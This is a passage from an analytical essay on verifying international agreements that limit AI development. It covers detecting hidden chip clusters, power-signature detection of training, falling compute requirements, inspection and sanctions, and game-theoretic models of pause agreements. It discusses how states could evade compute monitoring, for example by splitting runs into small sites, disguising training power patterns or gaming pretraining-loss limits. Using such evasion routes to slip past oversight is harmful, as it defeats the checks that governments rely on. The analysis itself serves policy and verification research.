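The first two rows differ greatly. Ten thousand chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. By contrast, millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity as 100 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their estimate comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program searched satellite images for known data centres. The program found every one above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. The true limit may be lower, because the sample included only four small sites and intelligence agencies have better images and more time.

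The limit also applies only to data centres that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a state hiding a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. The 20,000-chip project is only about twice the smallest size that satellites can reliably find under good conditions.

### Splitting the project into small sites

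A developer can spread its chips across several sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges changes with the others. Nobody has published how well this works for the largest models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

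Parshall asked whether electricity records could reveal secret AI sites. The study starts with "islands" of 16 H100 chips, the largest that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each island draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, so it could not pass for a home. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average.

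An AI site also uses power around the clock, while most businesses use much less at night. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had power use nearly as steady as an AI site's. An island with its own meter would therefore stand out, and inspectors could visit the few other places with similarly steady use.

Electricity companies already find hidden users of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility compared the power flowing into each part of the grid with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the thefts by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 illegal sites were operating at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts.

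An island that shares a meter with a much larger business would not show up in these records, so inspectors would have to visit businesses. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hold a 16-chip island. Parshall calculates how many random visits would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one island within two years.

| Size of training run | 16-chip islands needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year in the worst case |
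|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 operations | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 operations | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

These numbers are manageable, since the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Splitting a run across more islands gives inspectors more chances to find one, just as it is easier to find one of fifty missiles hidden in different places than to find a single hidden missile. A smaller run is harder to find because it needs fewer islands, which would be a problem for inspectors if small runs become dangerous.

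Deterrence may not require a 95 percent chance of detection. In the earlier example of a disarmed rival, cheating stopped being worthwhile at 63 percent. For the run of 10^26 operations, inspectors could reach that level with about 900 visits a year. But Parshall assumes that inspectors always recognise an island when they visit its site. If they recognised only half, they would need about twice as many visits.

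The larger problem is that Parshall's method relies on honest electricity records. A government can reasonably rely on them when looking for a company or a criminal group in its own territory. But a foreign government suspected of hiding a project may control the electricity company, the meters and the list of buildings. Foreign inspectors would then need their own meters on the grid and the right to enter thousands of ordinary businesses, which no nuclear agreement has required.

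### Forbidden training in a declared data centre

A state could also break a cap without hiding any chips, by telling inspectors that a data centre is running finished models when it is training a new one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether power meter readings can be used to distinguish the two.

During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again. Each cycle takes about a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Running a finished model for many customers produces a more irregular pattern. Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that follows the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. Given five minutes of readings taken at least twice a second, the program detected 96 percent or more of training runs, with a false alarm in 1 percent of cases.

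A false-alarm rate of one percent is too high for a meter that runs continuously, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods and each site would produce about three false alarms. Combining a full day's readings works better. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the program still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise in the study. In small-scale tests, that disguise raised the compute needed for training by 93 to 267 percent. Even at the 0.1 percent rate, a network of 1,000 data centres would produce about one false alarm a day.

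All the power readings were simulated, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. If the results hold in real data centres, cheating in a declared data centre would be riskier than building a secret one, especially since inspectors would also have other ways to check the declared centre's work.

### Could a state put the chips under the sea?

An underwater data centre is a set of sealed containers on the seabed, cooled by the surrounding water. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and less than 1 percent of them failed. The Chinese company Highlander operates small commercial ones. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in such data centres.

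They conclude that power and cooling would be manageable. The site would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing undersea cables could easily carry. It would also need 75 to 100 containers of 2 megawatts each, whereas Microsoft's container used 0.24 megawatts and had no AI chips.

Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding AI chips under the sea. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix the problem by replacing or reconnecting a part. Under the sea, the operator would have to raise a container or install many spare parts and connections in advance.

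Inspectors would have trouble finding the site once it was running. Its heat would disperse before reaching the surface in most coastal waters, and satellites cannot see objects at that depth. An underwater microphone might pick up the hum of the electrical equipment from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds. At that range, the microphone would also usually be inside the suspected country's territorial waters.

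Construction would be much easier to notice. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, so few shipyards have experience with large pressure-resistant hulls. About 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables. Satellites can watch the shipyards and follow the ships, which would probably have to return for repairs.

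A site completed before the agreement would escape the first check, but repairs to the site might still reveal it. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites a much less likely way to cheat than underground sites or ordinary industrial buildings, which are easier to build and maintain. Their study does not make these likelier sites any easier to detect.

### Informants and intelligence agencies

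*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check an agreement. Three use equipment in or near the chips, and three depend on people: whistle-blower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These last three need no new technology, so governments could start using them at once, but nobody can predict how well they will work. Whistle-blowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the staff lie.

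A large AI project has to give many people access, including researchers and the workers who install servers, repair them, and run the power and cooling. Spreading the chips over many sites increases their number. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster would need about one technician visit a year, and that electricians, internet providers and the host's employees might also notice it.

Suppose 300 people know what the project is for, and each has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in any year. The secret then has a 45 percent chance of coming out within two years. At the much lower rate of the Soviet biological weapons programme, about one disclosure per 15,000 person-years, the chance is only 4 percent. An AI project has an advantage over a hidden bomb because it may need to stay secret for only a year or two.

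Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's permission. They might intercept messages, recruit a staff member or break into a computer network, and could tell inspectors which buildings to visit. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed also include monitoring where AI researchers work, since it would be suspicious if a group of specialists suddenly left their jobs. But other countries cannot easily check an accusation that depends on secret sources.

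### How does this compare with a bomb's worth of plutonium?

Nobody has measured the overall chance of finding a secret AI project. A rough calculation can still show how it compares with the chance of finding hidden plutonium. If three methods work independently and have chances p₁, p₂ and p₃ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

The table applies this to a two-year search. The plutonium comes from the old stock of a large nuclear power, and 20 people know about it. The chances for insiders use the two disclosure rates above. The AI figures for chip records and for satellites and power records are guesses, because no study provides them.

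| Method | 8 kg of old plutonium | 20,000-chip AI project |
|---|---|---|
| An insider reveals it | 0.3–4% | 4–45% |
| Records of chips or material | About 0 | 12–25% |
| Satellites and power records | About 0 | 25–50% |
| At least one | 0.3–4% | 37–79% |

Checking records would almost certainly not reveal the plutonium, because 8 kilograms is far smaller than the uncertainty in the total. The AI project is many times easier to find, even if the guesses are too high. Halving both low-end guesses would still leave a 21 percent chance of detection.

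That may not be enough to deter cheating. With the payoffs used earlier, deterrence required a 63 percent chance of detection, or 73 percent if the cheater could keep some of the benefits after being caught. The range in the table includes both numbers, but it counts every discovery within two years, and only discoveries that leave time to respond can deter. The methods are also not really independent, since a government that can hide a project from satellites is probably also good at keeping its employees quiet.

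### The same model needs fewer chips every year

Better designs let weapon makers use somewhat less fissile material, but below a certain amount the chain reaction dies out. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has kept falling so far, and no comparable limit is known.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the fall by putting many AI models on one scale. Tests of AI quickly become too easy, so an old model and a new one have often never taken the same test. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests and assumed that

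score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models have scores on several tests, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues then compare capability with training compute and estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

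Other estimates vary widely. An earlier study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that estimate and another of 3.22-fold a year, which is based on falling prices for running models and has a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold.

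The next table starts with a capability that takes 20,000 H100s two years to train and shows how many H100s would be enough later. Parshall uses the table's slowest rate, 1.5-fold a year, for a world in which an agreement has slowed research.

| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 13,300 | 8,900 | 5,900 | 13 years |
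| 3-fold | 6,700 | 2,200 | 740 | 4.8 years |
| 6-fold | 3,300 | 560 | 93 | 3 years |

If the number of chips the project needs falls by a factor of three or six each year, it will drop below the 10,000-chip limit for satellite detection within eight months. At a factor of 1.5, this takes about 20 months. The million missing chips would also become more dangerous even if nobody moved them, because they could supply more projects. They are enough for fifty projects at first, and at a factor of six they would be enough for 1,800 two years later.

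A secret project is less likely to be detected if it uses fewer chips. Suppose a project needs only 2,000 chips, satellites cannot detect it, 100 people know about it, and chip records have a 5 percent chance of revealing it. It would then have a 6 to 22 percent chance of being discovered within two years, instead of 37 to 79 percent. Random inspections would raise that chance, but a project split among small sites would have more than 100,000 buildings to choose from.

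Newer chips make a secret project harder to detect by its power use because they need less power for the same computing. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s draw 26 kilowatts with cooling, while Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 chips draw about 15 kilowatts for the same computing power.

Recent evidence suggests that the compute needed to train highly capable models has already fallen further than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable in the world, with fewer than 10^26 operations. On Parshall's assumptions, 2,000 H100s could perform that many operations in two years, using about 3 megawatts. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls this very bad news for agreements that depend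 on monitoring compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations.

Progress may also have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) looks at OpenAI's data on how well 13 of the company's models predict unseen computer code. The models' errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Developers can also reduce errors by using more compute, so this does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times faster.

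These rates could change. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments on large numbers of chips, so an agreement that limited those experiments might slow the decline. In the table, a rate of 1.5-fold a year gives thirteen years, while sixfold gives three. A cheater would also have to know the best methods, and would have to discover or steal any that were unpublished.

### Capability that comes after training

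Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers usually measure pretraining by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. Unlike a cap on compute, a limit on loss would not loosen as training methods become more efficient, because loss measures how well a model predicts text, regardless of how many chips the developer used.

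However, pretraining loss doesn't measure progress from the second stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the two models are 0.74 apart and the best models have been improving by about 0.55 a year, so o3 was about sixteen months of progress ahead of GPT-4o.

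Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that a limit on how far developers could lower their pretraining loss would give them more reason to seek gains from reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Developers could also improve their methods while the limit was in force, then advance quickly once it was lifted. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure, because a very capable model can still score badly on the text that inspectors choose. They still think a limit would be useful alongside other measures.

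A cap on all training operations would cover reinforcement learning, because that also takes chips. It would not cover the gains that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes to using more compute when a finished model runs. Pursuing those gains would violate the agreement only if it also limited how states run their models, and even then, inspectors who looked only for training would not find the violation.

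A developer's compute still gives inspectors some evidence of what its models can do. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted the limits to earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four of six tests, later models stayed within the limits about as often as predicted, with an error below 2 percent. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. A compute cap may therefore limit some abilities fairly well, but it is least reliable for reasoning, which matters a great deal for AI research.

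### Could inspectors test capability directly?

An agreement could limit test scores instead of compute, as in the earlier example of a cyberattack test. But a model could stay below a limit on its overall score and still be exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test than expected from their overall capability, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on a test with images. The parties would therefore have to agree on separate tests for each ability they feared.

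The tests are also falling behind the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Each new test needs longer and harder problems, and its designers need skilled people to work through the same problems for comparison.

Scher and Thiergart describe three further conditions for testing another state's model. The inspectors must know that they have the real model, not a weaker substitute. The process must protect the model from theft and keep the test questions from the model's owner. And the test must reveal what the model can do. Some chips have a protected area that runs only programs both sides have approved, which could help with the first two conditions, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined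 government. Hardware cannot ensure the third condition, because that depends on how good the test is.

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes detect an undeclared weapons programme, because their network of sensors can pick up a test explosion. Running a forbidden AI model produces no such signal outside the data centre, so inspectors can test only the models they know about. To find out whether there are others, they would still have to look for the chips that run them.

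## Would a violation be found in time to answer it?

After inspectors find a secret AI project, governments still have to respond before the violator benefits from it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the arms control debate neglected this step. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. In January 1961 he put the point to a wider audience in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?".

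*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's article. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and he doubted that the injured country would maintain the sanctions once it had other policies to protect. He had little faith in world opinion because "memory is so short".

Iklé divided military responses into restorative and punitive ones. In a restorative response, the injured country does what it would have done if the agreement had never existed. This may not deter a violator, which gains if nobody notices and otherwise ends up where it started, an attitude Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In a punitive response, the injured country arms more heavily than it would have without the agreement. Iklé thought this a better deterrent, but the country must show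 beforehand that it would pay for a larger defence budget and risk a faster arms race.

The difference affects L, the cheater's loss if others catch it in time. If a government thinks it would be just as well off with no agreement, a restorative response would leave it no worse off, so L is zero. With a gain of 100 and a cost of 5, inspectors would then need a 95 percent chance of catching it in time to deter cheating, compared with 63 percent when L is 50.

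Roberts adds that other countries may not help. Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. Governments also dispute the evidence, which takes time. In the 1980s many American allies did not believe US claims that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts suspects that governments sometimes argue about American evidence because it is easier than joining in a punishment.

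### How nuclear agreements buy time

The IAEA estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to make bomb components from metal, one to three weeks from pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months from spent reactor fuel. The IAEA glossary defines detection time as the time available to notice a step toward a bomb, and inspectors use it to decide how often to visit. They look for states taking a whole significant quantity of material at once or a little at a time.

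If inspectors visited once a month, they would usually discover in time that a state had removed spent fuel. But a state that removed plutonium metal just after a visit could finish the components about three weeks before the next visit.

Inspectors can visit more often, or an agreement can keep the state further from a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied heavily on the second method. Before the negotiations, Iran would have needed two to three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The deal's limits on enrichment raised this to about 12 months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). In remarks published by the United States Institute of Peace, Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary who helped negotiate the deal, said the world would have "more than enough time to respond" if Iran's programme proved not to be peaceful.

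If inspectors needed one of those 12 months to notice a breakout and governments needed two to agree on a response, nine would remain to carry it out. With a breakout time of three months, none would remain, although Iran would still have had to build the bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the deal's limits. By December 2020, the breakout time had fallen to three or four months.

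### What the attacks on Iran achieved

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The European Leadership Network's *Significant achievements, yet Iran's nuclear challenge remains unresolved* says the attacks set the programme back several years. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear sites, and ended with a memorandum in June.

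Nobody outside Iran knows what happened to its enriched uranium. In June 2025 Iran had 440 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. At 60 percent, that amount contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, the agency inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

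An attack can interrupt verification, as it did at a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Vehicles have regularly come and gone near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran is believed to store enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

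The June memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). But talks on a fuller agreement have stalled, and President Trump said in November that the United States did not need one.

CFR's *Better-Than-Nothing Deals* concludes that military strikes are not decisive. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) argues that strikes may still deter other countries, which now have to consider the risk of attack as well as sanctions. Both could be right. The strikes on Iran delayed its nuclear programme by destroying plants, but inspectors lost track of nuclear material they had been measuring. Any deterrent effect on other countries is hard to observe because it would consist of weapons programmes they never started.

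An attack on a secret data centre might have a similar downside if the cheater responded by expelling inspectors from all its other data centres. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the countries most able to break an AI agreement have them.

### A model of two countries that pause AI

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long two rivals could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI when one is six months behind the other. His test case is Plan A, a proposed pause in which the United States and China would stop trying to make their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either country could secretly break the pause.

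If the follower cheats, it advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader's more advanced work, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but there is less left to learn as the gap closes. If the follower's own research adds a fixed amount a each month, the gap is G and diffusion closes a share δ of it, the follower catches a leader that has stopped after

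T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Gan's starting values give about 16 months. In the full model the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and better AI, so it catches up in 12 months. That is still twice the original lead.

These 12 months are the leader's response window. If it notices and restarts before they run out, it will still be ahead.

Gan gives each country the same illustrative values. Surviving is worth 1, and sole control over the future is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, so the four payoffs are

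- cooperation, where both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- breakout, where a country advances and its rival does not respond: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- race, where both advance: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting, where a country stays paused while its rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Each cell of the table lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
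| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like two countries that each want to be the only one with bombs, so without monitoring, both sides advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0.

### Why a 32 percent chance of detection can be enough

With monitoring, a country that finds its rival cheating in time can restart its own development. Both then get the race payoff of 1.0. If P is the chance of a timely finding, a country does at least as well by complying when

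3.2(1 − P) + 1.0P ≤ 2.5

This is true if P is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. A cheater gains 0.7 over cooperation if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival catches it. In the example of a disarmed nuclear rival, the possible gain was twice the possible loss, so P had to be at least 63 percent for deterrence.

The response to cheating in Gan's example is purely restorative in Iklé's sense, because it puts the cheater in the race it would have faced without an agreement. This deters cheating because both countries value the agreement highly. If cooperation were worth only 1.2, barely more than a race, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise to 91 percent.

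At 32 percent, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The agreement can still hold, because a government that calculates the way Gan assumes would not cheat. The agreement offers much less protection against a leader who enjoys taking risks or overestimates the benefits of a breakout.

Better monitoring would improve those odds, but the countries have to be willing to pay for it. Gan assumes that inspectors make findings at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). To reach the 32 percent needed for deterrence, the rate must satisfy

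m ≥ 0.383/w

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, which means one finding every 31 months on average.

Each country pays 27m for monitoring. It gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will join only if 27m is no more than 1.5, or

m ≤ 0.056

The window must be at least 6.89 months for monitoring to deter cheating without costing more than the agreement is worth.

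At the start, the most monitoring these countries would pay for gives only a 49 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. They would need more than three times as much monitoring to cut a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent.

The rough calculation for a secret project of 20,000 chips gave a 37 to 79 percent chance of discovery within two years. If discovery is equally likely in each year that the project remains secret, the chance within the first 12 months is 21 to 54 percent. The 32 percent that Gan's example requires falls inside this range, so detection might be good enough at first.

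### Why the time to respond gets shorter

Companies keep installing chips during a pause because they still serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which means it quadruples in a year. Since quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, a secret project that began a year later could work twice as fast. It would have the same gap to close, because both countries have stopped advancing, but could close it sooner.

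| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Cooperation payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After a year, the follower needs 8.6 months to catch up. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a violation would have worked at the start but would now be too slow. After two years, the follower needs only 5.7 months. Monitoring could still deter a violation, but the payoff from cooperating would fall to 0.70, so both countries would prefer to race for a payoff of 1.0. Cooperation remains worthwhile until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months.

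The shorter window also makes a violation less likely to be found in time. At month 24, the same rough estimate would give only a 10 to 31 percent chance of finding a 20,000-chip project within 5.7 months. Even the top of that range is slightly below the chance needed for deterrence.

Gan varies the inputs one at a time to see what would make the agreement last longer or end sooner.

| Change | Cooperation lasts until month |
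|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, a cheater could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

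Matched safety research makes the pause safer. In Gan's example, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. The countries then have less reason to cheat and can accept more monitoring. The follower loses this benefit if it breaks the agreement, because both countries promise to match their safety research only while they comply.

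If governments spend one month arguing about evidence before the leader can restart, the agreement ends about four months earlier. The disputes that Roberts describes could easily take longer than a month.

The follower's catch-up time falls in this model because chips accumulate, so an agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would keep the window from shrinking. Such an agreement would be harder to negotiate because ordinary customers use the same chips. In practice, the window might still shrink if people outside the agreement kept publishing more efficient training methods.

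Countries that are more evenly matched have less time to respond to a violation. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. An agreement could then never start at the original monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost. If the two countries were also equal in capability, a cheater would be ahead at once, so the agreement could work only if a small lead were not decisive. If a decisive lead required the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause, cooperation could last until month 12.4, but if six months of progress were enough, cooperation could never start.

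### How much depends on Gan's assumptions?

The payoffs are invented, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Modest changes to the payoffs can move the date a long way. For example, the main case assumes that each country would get half the control in a race. If the leader expected 55 percent instead, the follower would have more to gain from a breakout and less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8.

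In the main case, Gan calculates how the follower's catch-up time shrinks but assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. More chips would help the leader cheat faster too. If the leader's breakout is decisive once it makes the progress that would have taken 12 months at the start, the follower's response window shrinks faster than the leader's, and cooperation ends at month 12.4.

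Gan also treats a temporary lead as decisive. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen models, but it can then no longer learn from the leader, and its own research is much slower. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, at month 39.6. The follower's violation is therefore worth 3.2 only if it can use its temporary lead to do something with lasting effects, such as attack the leader's computer networks. The violation achieves much less if what matters is who builds the most advanced system first.

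In the model, inspectors never make false accusations, and every finding is public and convincing. Real monitoring would produce some false alarms, so a government might wait for a second finding before it restarted development. Waiting would require a longer window or more monitoring.

The 18.9-month date is therefore a worked example rather than a forecast. The finding that a growing stock of chips gives a cheater a faster start is more robust, because it does not depend on the payoffs.

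### Would the injured country really restart?

In Gan's example, the injured country gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so its threat to restart is credible. Restarting recovers half the control over the future, worth 2, and the country has a 60 percent chance of surviving to benefit from it, so the expected gain is 1.2. Subtracting 0.6 for additional development costs and 0.2 for a 20-percentage-point increase in its chance of losing everything leaves a net gain of 0.4.

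The threat loses credibility if racing is very dangerous. If two racing countries faced an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the recovered control would be worth only 0.4, less than the development costs alone. A cheater that knew this could ignore the threat, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

Gan's simulated race has about this level of risk. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with the simulated ones, restarting becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation is worthwhile only until month 10.4. Low risk is also a problem, because the countries gain less by avoiding a race. If unrestrained development carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, cooperation would end almost immediately at the original monitoring cost.

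A threat to restart looks more credible in Tan's model of an AI race, where holding back doesn't make a country safer, than in Gan's, where a second racer doubles the risk. Gan's assumption seems more realistic if two hurried projects can each go wrong, and Tan's if the first system to succeed determines what happens next.

A limited response might be easier to believe than a full race. The injured country could announce that it would train a model as capable as the cheater's and then stop. This would remove much of the cheater's lead without committing both sides to continue racing. However, inspectors would need to know how capable the secret model was, and the cheater would have an incentive to exaggerate its progress or play it down, whichever helped it more.

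### Sanctions and sabotage

Sanctions are less dangerous than a race, and governments could impose them without much risk of war. But they would probably work too slowly to stop a project already under way. A cheater cut off from new chips could keep using the ones it already has. Gan calculates that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity from the start of the leader's pause would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to only 13.3. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would lengthen that time to 14.9 months, so better protection for the leader's methods might delay the follower more than a chip embargo would.

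Sanctions could still deter by making L larger. A country that expected to lose access to foreign markets for ten years might decide that a few months' lead was not worth it. But it would have to believe that other countries would keep the sanctions in place for years, and Iklé thought they would struggle to do so. A country as important to world trade as the United States or China would have especially good reason to expect others to lift them early.

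Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a more forceful response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable its projects, through means ranging from covert sabotage and hacking to bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

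Sabotage has one clear advantage over restarting development, because it slows the cheater without the injured country resuming a dangerous project of its own. If it delayed the cheater by six months, governments would have six more months to negotiate or prepare.

Attacking a secret project requires better information than deciding to restart. An informant might reveal that the project exists without knowing where all its chips are. A government could restart on that evidence, but it could not bomb a building it had not located. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made a broader form of this objection in a 2025 AI Frontiers article, arguing that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress much more reliably than they can. With unreliable information, a state might attack a harmless project or miss the dangerous one.

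The threat also differs from nuclear deterrence in timing. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack on its territory, but under MAIM a country must attack first, based on a prediction of what a rival's AI will soon be able to do. If the rival has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war. A government might take that risk if it expected the rival to become invincible otherwise, but it would hardly do so over a training run slightly above a cap.

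A threat of covert sabotage is easier to believe, and the sabotage is less likely to cause a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. An AI training run would be similarly vulnerable, but developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can usually return to an earlier version after a failure. Sabotage also deters poorly if the victim thinks its equipment just broke down.

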